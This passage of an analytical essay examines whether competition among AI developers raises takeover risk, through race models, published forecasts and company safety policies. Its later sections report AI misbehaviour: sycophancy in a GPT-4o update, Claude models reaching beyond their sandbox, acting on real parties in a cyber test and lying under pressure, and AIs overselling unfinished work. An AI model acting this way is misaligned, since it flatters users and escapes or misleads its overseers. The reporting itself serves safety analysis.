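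This calculation doesn't assume any rivalry. The result would be the same 41% for five developers who had never heard of one another, or for five well-meaning developers who each had a 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one. An agreement to stop competing wouldn't remove that risk, but it would remove any extra recklessness due to pressure. If pressure raised each developer's chance from 10% to 15%, the total for five would rise from 41% to 56%.

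It is doubtful that developers' decisions are independent, partly because they work under the same conditions. For example, there might be an even chance of a fierce race, in which each developer has an 18% chance of deploying recklessly, and a calm one, in which each has a 2% chance. Each developer's average chance is still 10%, but the chance that at least one deploys recklessly falls from 41% to 36% with five developers and from 65% to 52% with ten. If all developers always acted alike, it would be 10% regardless of their number.

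Developers also react to one another. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race game in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

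The two researchers had predicted in advance that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that willingness to take risks would explain unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. When they explored the data further, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's last move. An unsafe move nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The experiment had no group of people playing alone, so it can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to having a rival.

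How imitation affects the 41% depends on what the 10% means. If the 10% is each developer's chance of acting recklessly unprompted, imitation doesn't change the 41% chance that at least one does, but it increases the number who follow. That increase would matter a good deal if, as Carlsmith suggests, many deployments can together cause a catastrophe that no single one would.

### What a developer without rivals would still get wrong

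*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that the only drawback of precautions is lost speed, which doesn't matter to a team without rivals. Such a team would therefore take every precaution, so the model's assumptions make rivalry the source of all the danger. In reality, precautions also cost money and reduce performance, and delay postpones profits even for a monopolist.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) include that motive in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, two firms advance a technology that becomes both more profitable and more dangerous, and a disaster would permanently end all profits. Each firm stops when more progress no longer seems worth the risk. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the leading firm always goes at least as far as a monopolist would, and that rivalry can take it further. In one of their illustrations, if the two firms split the market evenly whatever they do, they stop when the accumulated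 chance of disaster is about 22%. If market share depends on who is ahead, they may continue until it is about 78%. The firms accept the 22% risk because they have only their own profits to lose, not because of rivalry, and a firm that also counted everyone else's losses would stop sooner.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) separates rivalry from externalities more directly. Gan models three laboratories that decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. A laboratory that finishes early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. The starting figure of 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

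| What the laboratories respond to | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| They race for the prize, and each counts only a third of the danger it adds | 75% |
| They race for the prize, but each counts all the danger it adds | 33% |
| Speed doesn't help to win the prize, but each counts only a third of the danger it adds | 12% |
| All follow one rule, chosen for their joint benefit | 6% |

The race and the externality make each other worse, since a laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger will take much bigger risks for the same prize. Ending the race first closes 91% of the gap between the starting risk of 75% and 6%. If the laboratories already count all the danger, ending the race closes only 39% of the gap. On average, the race accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the starting risk is 25%.

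Rivalry's large share partly reflects an assumption. Gan set the benefit of finishing early so that racing laboratories would put half their computing power into capability research. If that benefit were half as large, the 75% would fall to 49%. The externality covers only harm to the other laboratories, so even the 6% excludes losses to the public.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, count overconfidence as a separate reason why companies may do too little about safety. It doesn't appear in the table because Gan's laboratories know exactly how dangerous their work is. With overconfidence, as with the honest mistakes Carlsmith describes, removing rivals would help mainly by allowing more time for testing. Askell and colleagues also think a company that could permanently keep competitors out would probably face weaker market pressure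 to be safe, because its customers couldn't switch to a rival.

### What keeps safety up in other industries

Askell and colleagues explain the drug industry's safety much as Carlsmith does. Regulators can ban a product or fine its maker, injured people can sue, and customers can buy from someone else, so companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, a regulator can set a minimum safety level s, and the teams then compete without going below it.

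An invented example shows how penalties change the choice. Two companies each earn 10 if both are careful and 4 if both are careless. If only one is careless, it earns 12 and the careful one earns nothing. Carelessness then pays whatever the other company does. Now suppose careless companies can expect to pay 3 in fines or damages. If p is the chance that the other company is careful, being careful pays when

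10 × p > 9 × p + 1 × (1 − p)

which means that p must be more than 50%. With a penalty of 3, two companies that trust each other will be careful and two that don't will not. With a penalty above 4, care pays whatever the other company does.

Askell and colleagues think these protections are weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex system is. Many of the people it might harm aren't customers, and a large enough disaster would cost more than the company could pay. Regulators may not understand the technology, and companies can move to a country with looser rules. A takeover would be an extreme case, since it might leave nobody able to sue or switch to another supplier. Penalties after the event could deter smaller failures, but protection against takeover has to be in place before deployment.

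Industries can also police themselves. Askell and colleagues compare the American nuclear industry's inspection body, which commentators generally regard as fairly successful, with a less successful chemical industry programme. They suggest that the nuclear body may have worked better because a government regulator could monitor it and impose real sanctions. One respondent to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, proposed that AI developers form a mutual insurance company to police each other and share safety research.

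Safety requirements can help even if the race continues. In Gan's model, requiring each laboratory to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The chance would fall further if the laboratories didn't respond by raising the share they devote to capability research from 50% to 75%.

Competition would also do less harm if coming first were worth less. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies that enter a market later often do better, because they can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes. They describe their analysis as pessimistic, in that it assumes at least a moderate advantage from being first.

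### When the danger makes rivals hold back

Fear of a shared disaster can restrain competitors. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium and the firms can sustain restraint. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and restraint are stable.

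With the values from one of the intermediate cases in *Racing to Ruin*, two firms level with safety earn about 0.40 per unit of current profit if both keep pace with it, and 0.345 if both race. A leader that slows down temporarily while its rival never does earns only 0.340, so it races. Each firm would rather hold back if the other does too. *Racing to Ruin* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused.

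In this model, developers race when the danger is small compared with the profits. In practice they would act on their beliefs about the danger, so underestimating it could start a race that accurate knowledge would have prevented. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to governments and argues that self-interest could lead countries to adopt a moratorium on superintelligence.

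These results differ from the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous, because teams in that paper choose their safety level once and can't respond to one another. Restraint is easier to sustain when firms can see a rival slow down and do the same, or see it speed up and retaliate. AI companies make safety decisions repeatedly over years, so the later model fits them better in this respect.

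The effect of one company slowing down alone is less clear. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment to caution leads rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and they may speed up when the prize is small. Even when rivals slow down, they only partly match the first company's slowdown, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to all of them.

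### When the prize is faster research

A developer can also benefit from a system it never sells, by using it to write code, design experiments and analyse results for the next one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that companies will deploy the most advanced future systems internally first. Some have already begun to use AI to help build its successors. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, has said its model Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude", and its competitor OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

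When a system can speed up AI research, delaying its use also delays the developer's research. Suppose a new system would make research 50% faster, and its developer wants six months to test it. If the system were only a product, the developer would lose six months of sales while its research continued as usual. If it is a research tool, the developer gets six months' worth of research done in that time instead of nine, so an equally matched rival that skipped the tests would pull three months ahead. The rival's next system would then arrive sooner and could speed up its research again.

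Gan's scenario includes this kind of acceleration. At full speed, the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three, and Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in those last three months. If that is roughly right, developers will benefit most from careful testing when a month's delay loses them the most progress.

Customers also have less influence over internal systems. Askell and colleagues argue that if one leap in capability could give a company a huge advantage, its value would be "largely divorced from the process of getting market feedback". The company's own engineers would still reject a tool with visible faults, but if a system was useful and hid its aims, they might give it access to data and infrastructure that no customer's system would get.

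The need for revenue somewhat limits how much computing power developers devote to research, because serving customers requires the same chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool". Gan's model leaves customer revenue out of the laboratories' goals, so it may exaggerate how much they would devote to research. However, safety research also needs these chips and brings in no revenue directly.

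Secrecy makes restraint between rivals harder. In an extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms see each other's models only on release, so a firm can speed up unnoticed and build a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms can sustain restraint only if the delay before release is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could help rivals find out sooner. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a model creates no danger until its release. That is too optimistic for takeover, because a misaligned system used inside a company could try to gain control before anyone outside knew it existed.

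## Do other takeover estimates assume the same pressure?

More than thirty people besides Carlsmith have assigned probabilities to his six premises, and their overall estimates run from practically zero to more than 77%. Because they answered the same questions, readers can see which premises they disagree on. Some also explained how they expected companies and governments to behave. Other well-known estimates divide the problem into different steps, or barely divide it, which makes their assumptions about competition harder to find.

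### The superforecasters' 1%

Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment, a company that organises them, collected reviews of Carlsmith's report from 21 of them in September 2022. They worked alone at first, then moved to a shared platform where they could challenge one another and other superforecasters could add their views. These are the median answers from the last round, in May 2023.

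| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| Damage | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' six answers multiply to only 0.2%. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since medians of separate answers needn't multiply to the median overall answer, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact figures. Leaving out the catastrophe premise, the other five multiply to about 0.5%, roughly a tenth of Carlsmith's 5.4% for takeover.

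The superforecasters thought that powerful systems were more likely than Carlsmith did, that the incentives to build them were stronger, and that the alignment problem was harder. Their answers to these three questions multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for his. Their takeover estimate is lower than his only because they gave damage and disempowerment a combined probability of 1.25%, against his 26%. Combining their first three answers with his answers on damage and disempowerment gives 10.9%, double his own figure.

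That optimism could be about how people will behave or about how capable AI systems will be. One forecaster might expect companies to supervise doubtful systems closely and regulators to step in after the first accident. Another might expect careless releases of systems too limited to do a trillion dollars of damage. Both would give a low estimate for damage, so we can't tell from the medians which view lay behind the forecasts. The medians do show that the typical superforecaster wasn't counting on easy alignment or weak incentives.

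The median estimate for damage was 25%, but individual answers differed enormously. One superforecaster with AI expertise was certain of the difficulty premise but gave 0.001% for damage. Another, without that expertise, was certain of both difficulty and damage, gave 20% for disempowerment, and arrived at 12% overall.

The superforecasters' record on AI gives some reason to doubt low damage estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 questions from a separate tournament, all with answers that are now known. Forecasters there underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so more than others. This counts against a low estimate much more if it assumes the systems will be weak than if it assumes people will react sensibly, because the AI questions were about test scores and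 hardly touched on people's reactions.

A survey could partly isolate the extra risk from competition by asking forecasters a pair of questions, one assuming a close race and the other a secure lead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) used a similar method to partly isolate the extra risk from rapid AI progress, asking forecasters many questions under specific scenarios for that progress.

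### Optimists for different reasons

Open Philanthropy had earlier asked twelve other people for reviews, among them philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, it asked them for only a "loose sense" of their views, so small differences between their answers mean little. The table shows nine of the twelve.

| Reviewer | Difficulty | Damage | Disempowerment | Overall |
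|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 75% | 90% | 95% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 75% | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 65% | 80% | 50% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 70% | 63% | 64% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 50% | 40% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 80% | 10% | 90% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 40% | 65% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 15% | 50% | 30% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

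Thorstad and Garfinkel were optimistic mainly about the AI systems themselves. Thorstad wanted a better argument that capable systems would tend to seek power, and doubted that people would permanently lose power to them. Garfinkel thought developers might find it easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power. On views like these, competition hardly affects the risk of takeover, because a company that rushes out a system with no tendency to seek power may harm its customers but won't cause a takeover.

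The anonymous engineer, who worked on an AI research team, thought alignment much harder than Carlsmith did but still put the chance of serious damage at only 10%. The engineer expected people to learn from early failures, and rejected the comparison with climate change because far fewer organisations will be able to build such systems than can emit greenhouse gases. This optimism about how people will behave depends on a view of competition, since a handful of companies can strike a bargain that billions of emitters can't. If the bargain failed and serious damage followed, the engineer put the chance of disempowerment at 90%.

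Aschenbrenner gave the same figures as Carlsmith for difficulty and damage, but halved the figure for disempowerment. One of his reasons was that many actors would hold power and could use cybersecurity, control over computing hardware and other AI systems against a misaligned one. More developers mean more chances of a reckless deployment, but they may also make takeover harder, because a misaligned system would have to defeat everyone else's defences. That protection disappears if the other developers' systems are also misaligned and act together, which is one of the exceptions Aschenbrenner allowed.

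Nanda and Kokotajlo gave reasons for a higher estimate other than a race between developers. Nanda complained that Carlsmith describes deployment as a rational weighing of costs and benefits and pays too little attention to bias. A founder who has spent ten years on a system may find it hard to believe that it is dangerous, with or without a rival. Kokotajlo was more pessimistic about society's response in general and pointed out that the world could fail to get a suitable warning in many ways.

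### A moderately hard problem and a short deadline

The highest estimate came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) used the three-premise version of the argument and gave the premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. He thought this was a bit low.

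Soares can give a figure like that without thinking alignment is nearly impossible. He wrote that he expected the problem to be too hard to solve between the day the first team has a sufficiently capable system and the day somebody deploys one, but not unheard-of in its difficulty. On this view, whether alignment is too hard depends on how much time there is to solve it. If it takes two years of extra work and the next team is six months behind, the first team can't finish in time. With a five-year lead it could, even though the technical problem would be the same.

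He argued that extending the deadline would require coordination across all of civilisation, which he considered out of reach. He also thought that somebody would have to use AI to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous system. A careful developer would then have the much harder task of stopping the careless ones as well as aligning its own system.

Competition is only part of his pessimism, as his examples of how the last stage might go make plain.

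- A state has obtained a copy of the system and is already using it in a risky way. The developers know their own version is unsafe, but release it because they think this is less dangerous than leaving the field to the state.
- The system is drawing up plans to kill everyone. Its developers retrain it until the plans stop appearing, although critics warn that this removes only the evidence.
- Staff who worry about misalignment have little influence inside the company, and their colleagues build the system over their objections.

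Only the first of these requires a rival developer. A monopolist could make the other two mistakes, though it would have more time to notice them. Soares expected people to convince themselves that things looked fine. He gave no figure for a world with a single developer, so the 77% can't be used to estimate what racing adds. He later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the "anyone" in the title includes careful developers who use anything like today's methods.

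In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith found the example of the stolen system quite imaginable, but thought that the head of a laboratory who saw plans for killing everyone would react much more strongly. He was less sure about subtler signs, and added that the kind of race would matter. He also expected regulation, bureaucracy and fear of new technology to slow large-scale deployment, even if nobody was especially worried about takeover. This would give developers years to study systems in limited use, instead of deploying them all at once and hoping for the best.

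Soares and Carlsmith disagreed most sharply about what people would do after a serious accident. Soares called the coronavirus pandemic a ten-trillion-dollar warning about biological risk and predicted that governments still wouldn't ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. He wrote that only a handful of academics defended this research, whereas AI would have enormous businesses behind it. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to the reaction to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He also imagined a disaster in which an AI system crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before anyone can stop it. After such a disaster, he expected research bans and even threats to bomb other countries' computing centres.

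Soares conceded that this particular disaster might be enough, but he didn't expect it to happen, because he thought AI would pass very quickly from being unable to do such harm to being able to kill everyone. The argument about whether governments learn from disasters therefore depended on how quickly AI capabilities improve, and a forecaster who changed their mind about that would also have to change their estimate of human behaviour.

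### One cause behind several premises

Soares also objected to the method, because someone who tries to be reasonably uncertain will put each premise near 50%. Six such premises multiply to 1.6% whatever the subject, while three give 12.5%. He called this the multi-stage fallacy and suspected that it explained much of the 5%. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* makes the same complaint about a blogger's five-stage estimate. Even a 90% chance of failure at every stage gives a product of only 59%, and 80% gives about a third.

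In his replies, Carlsmith argued that some claims do have several parts. Powerful AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a problem, and people have to fail to solve it, and a reasonable person can be unsure about each separately. He agreed that an underlying factor can make several premises true together, and gave general incompetence as a possible example.

Competition is another candidate, and it can raise the answer a good deal. Suppose three steps lead to a takeover, and there is an even chance of a fierce race. In a race each step has an 80% chance, and otherwise each has a 20% chance. The average for every step is 50%, so a forecaster who multiplies the averages gets 12.5%. The correct answer is

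0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 26%

The forecaster forgot that each step that happens is evidence of a race. Once the first step has happened, the chance that the world is in a race rises from 50% to 80%, so the forecaster should give the second step a 68% chance. If the second also happens, the third should get about 76%. In principle, Carlsmith's conditional probabilities already allow for this. But it is hard to check whether anyone's intuitions make the adjustment, and it is easy to miss when the estimate doesn't list competition separately.

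### Asking how the world becomes safe

Eli Lifland's 30% estimate uses the same six premises, but he thought they led readers to answers that were too low. He compared the problem to a board game, in which a good player thinks about how to reach a position where a win is nearly certain, as well as how to avoid the next loss. For AI, this would be a position in which nobody is likely to build and deploy a misaligned system that could take over. His example of a step towards it was an agreement among the main developers to slow down, with safer AI systems policing the rest and a great deal of alignment research in the meantime.

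Asking how a catastrophe happens is logically compatible with asking how safety is reached, but the two questions draw attention to different things. People asking the first tend to picture one dangerous system and wonder whether it would succeed, while those asking the second have to consider every organisation that could build such a system and how long the danger lasts. If there is a 3% chance each year that somebody causes a takeover, the total chance is 60% over thirty years, or 26% if the world reaches a stable position after ten. The 3% may depend on engineering, but competition strongly affects how soon the danger ends.

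Carlsmith replied that a complete account of success would bring in too much else, such as misuse of aligned AI and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state where no one deploys systems that disempower humanity, and said his report could have stressed this more. Lifland answered that a state can be stable enough to avoid disaster without being ideal, so forecasters could estimate the chance of reaching such a state without predicting everything else.

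Soares gave a small example of such an argument. To survive until 2070, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. He stressed that these weren't his own numbers. Carlsmith objected that people might survive without all three, which seems right, since a competent field could solve a hard problem, or an easy one quickly. Still, the example shows that moderate probabilities can produce a high risk as easily as a low one, depending on whether the argument lists requirements for survival or for disaster.

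### Estimates that start elsewhere

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at one in ten. In an interview that year with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he broke this down into roughly a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. The 20% has to cover alignment, deployment and everything people do in response.

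Ord's figures allow for the likelihood that people will take the risks more seriously as they grow, and he wrote that they would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. He put the total risk from all causes at one in six, and suggested it would be about one in three without that response. If the same doubling applied to AI, the risk from AI without a better response would be about one in five. But the difference reflects efforts to reduce risk in general, so a reader can't tell how much of it would come from rivals cooperating.

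Ord did separately estimate the effect of one kind of rivalry, war between great powers. He calls it a risk factor, meaning a condition that makes existential catastrophes more likely, and guesses that the total risk would fall by more than one percentage point without it. A forecaster could estimate the effect of competition between AI developers in the same way, which would be much more informative than one combined figure.

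*Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, published by 80,000 Hours in 2025, treats human conduct as a separate premise. Its first three premises are that people will probably build advanced systems with long-term goals, that such systems may be inclined to seek power, and that they could succeed in disempowering humanity. The fourth is that people might create them without enough safeguards, despite the risks. This premise covers developers who wrongly believe their systems are safe and those with incentives, including competition, to play down the danger. 80,000 Hours doesn't combine the premises into an overall probability, so the argument doesn't show how much competition adds to the risk.

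*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) starts from four ways humanity might avoid destruction by AI. Scientific obstacles could prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people could ban the research that would make it so. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals would. AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, the risk is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

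This makes the assumption about coordination explicit. Lowering the chance of a ban from 50% to 10%, while leaving the others at 50%, raises the risk from 6.25% to 11.25%. But the chance of a ban captures only part of the effect of competition. Rivals who can't agree to stop may also have less time to get their systems' goals right and less patience with oversight, so the two stories about living with powerful AI should become less likely too. And because disaster still requires four failures, someone who answers 50% to everything will again get a low estimate.

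Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, declines to give a percentage for takeover but says more about causes. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026), he guesses that if the arrival of very capable AI ends badly, it will be because many factors combined, and he compares this to the start of the First World War. In his sample story, job losses and a terrorist attack lead the US government to restrict new models, China and the United States develop AI in secret, and one side is tempted to strike first. Competition causes most of the harm in this story, but the result is a war between states, not a takeover by AI.

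Barak is more hopeful about misalignment. He thinks today's systems misread instructions or cut corners without pursuing hidden long-term goals, and that developers can probably reduce misalignment as systems improve, more through execution and investment than through new discoveries. If he is right, competition affects the risk of takeover mainly by changing how much developers invest in this work. But he distrusts remedies that leave fewer AI providers, because he fears that a few people could end up with too much power. He also warns that a pause covering only new models might make companies compete harder for customers while it lasted.

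In the last column below, "explicit" means that the reasoning mentions competition, "implicit" means that the figure must reflect some view of it, and "absent" means that the main reasons don't depend on competition.

| Estimate | Number | Scope and date | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 5%, later more than 10% | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070; 2021 and 2022 | Explicit in the reasons, but not a premise |
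| Superforecasters | 1% | Same; 2023 | Implicit, mainly in damage and disempowerment |
| Soares | More than 77% | Same; 2021 | Explicit, mixed with incompetence |
| Lifland | 30% | Same; 2022 | Explicit, as the problem of many actors |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | Same; 2021 | Absent |
| Ord | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century; 2020 | Implicit in the expected response |
| 80,000 Hours | No combined figure | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI; 2025 | Explicit, under a premise about safeguards |
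| Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne | 6.25% if every survival story gets 50% | Destruction of humanity by AI, no deadline; 2025 | Implicit, most visibly in the chance of a ban |
| Barak | None | Any very bad outcome from AI in the next decade or so; 2026 | Explicit, mostly in outcomes other than takeover |

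## Do AI companies deploy systems they know to be misaligned?

Any estimate built like Carlsmith's requires a guess about how developers will treat a system that shows signs of misalignment. In 2021 he had few examples of developers' behavior to draw on. By the end of 2026, AI companies had released several models with faults they documented themselves, and had delayed or withheld others. If misalignment includes flattery, dishonesty and trying to access files outside a permitted area, companies do sometimes release systems they know to be misaligned. Their record is much weaker evidence of what they would do with a system they suspected of seeking power.

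### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which millions of people used through ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

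During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers using several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

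Before the launch, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because of the users' positive response. It finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. It has since described the launch as the wrong call.

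OpenAI had a vague warning but no measurement, so this case falls between deploying a misaligned system unknowingly and deploying one knowingly. The company's account doesn't mention rivals, but that is only weak evidence that they played no part, because a company has little to gain by admitting that they did. Still, a monopolist that judged its updates by users' approval could easily have made the same mistake.

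The episode also weakens one of Carlsmith's reasons for optimism, that customers won't want products with visible faults. Customers' approval helped cause the fault during training and then helped the faulty model pass its final check. Market demand can't remove a fault that customers enjoy, at least until they have used the model for a few days.

OpenAI promised to consider blocking launches over deception, unreliability and similar behaviour. Until then, the tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned harm by malicious users, while its tests for deception had served more to track progress. OpenAI was also able to undo this mistake within days, which might not be possible with a system that resisted being replaced.

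### Claude outside the sandbox

Anthropic is a clearer example of a developer that recorded a fault in a model and released the model anyway. With each major model, the company publishes a system card, which describes its tests. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the model's behaviour in alignment tests to be roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, an earlier Claude model.

In tests that Anthropic reported in November 2026, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for its successor, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic published the comparison when it released the newer model, so it doesn't establish what the company knew when it released the older one. The drop suggests that developers can greatly reduce this sort of misbehaviour from one version to the next.

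The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had meanwhile seen similar behaviour from Mythos 5. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network, and left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The hacking safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models were off, so this rate isn't an estimate of how often ordinary customers would see such behaviour.

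Anthropic knew about the faults in Mythos 5.1, because it listed them in the system card. The model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to lie. An outside tester also saw it exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files it wasn't meant to reach, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity. Anthropic found other misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and judged that the model had been trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic found no overtly malicious acts and no long-term strategic deception.

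People disagree about whether to call faults like these misalignment. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, calls them misalignment in a "mundane behavioral sense" in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). In his experience, AI systems oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on large or difficult tasks. He writes that many people, especially employees of AI companies, believe that current systems are genuinely trying to do what they should. His evidence is personal experience, so it doesn't show how often these faults occur. But if he is right about those employees, some of them will release models that they believe are aligned and he considers misaligned, so the number of cases of known misalignment depends on whose description one uses.

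### A low risk that rests on weakness

One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is that the expected harm from what the company calls "known misalignment" is low. Others are that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Anthropic also argues that its precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, or from hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. So it accepts that some of its models are misaligned in some respects, and defends their use without reference to rivals, on the grounds that little harm is likely to follow.

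Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They considered the company's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

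The review was fairly brief and was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues didn't change their conclusions.

If they are right, Anthropic's releases up to that summer are poor evidence of either recklessness or caution, because releasing a flawed model doesn't risk a takeover if the model is too weak to carry one out. A more capable model with the same faults and the same precautions would be more dangerous. Anthropic has already met a mild form of this problem with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of part of that model's system card, the company thought it was the best-aligned model it had released by a significant margin, but also probably the one that posed the greatest risk from misalignment, since it could do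 more when it did misbehave.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers' safety policies provide the clearest evidence that competition affects their conduct. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions matched levels of capability with required safety measures, and that Anthropic had committed to pausing if it couldn't meet them.

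On 24 February 2026 Anthropic announced a rewritten policy without that commitment. Firstpost reported that the company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In a TIME interview quoted by Semafor, one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Here a developer did cite competition, but as a reason for withdrawing a promise rather than for releasing a particular model.

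Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, makes an argument similar to the earlier example of five developers who could each cause a takeover. If one developer pauses while the rest carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced systems. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It still lists measures it expects to take whatever its rivals do, but its commitments to delay now depend on where those rivals stand. The policy does not settle the case in the last row of this table.

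| Situation | What Anthropic commits itself to |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that its own is safe | Match or exceed their precautions overall, and delay until it does |
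| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor is close behind and its safety measures are weak | No commitment to delay |

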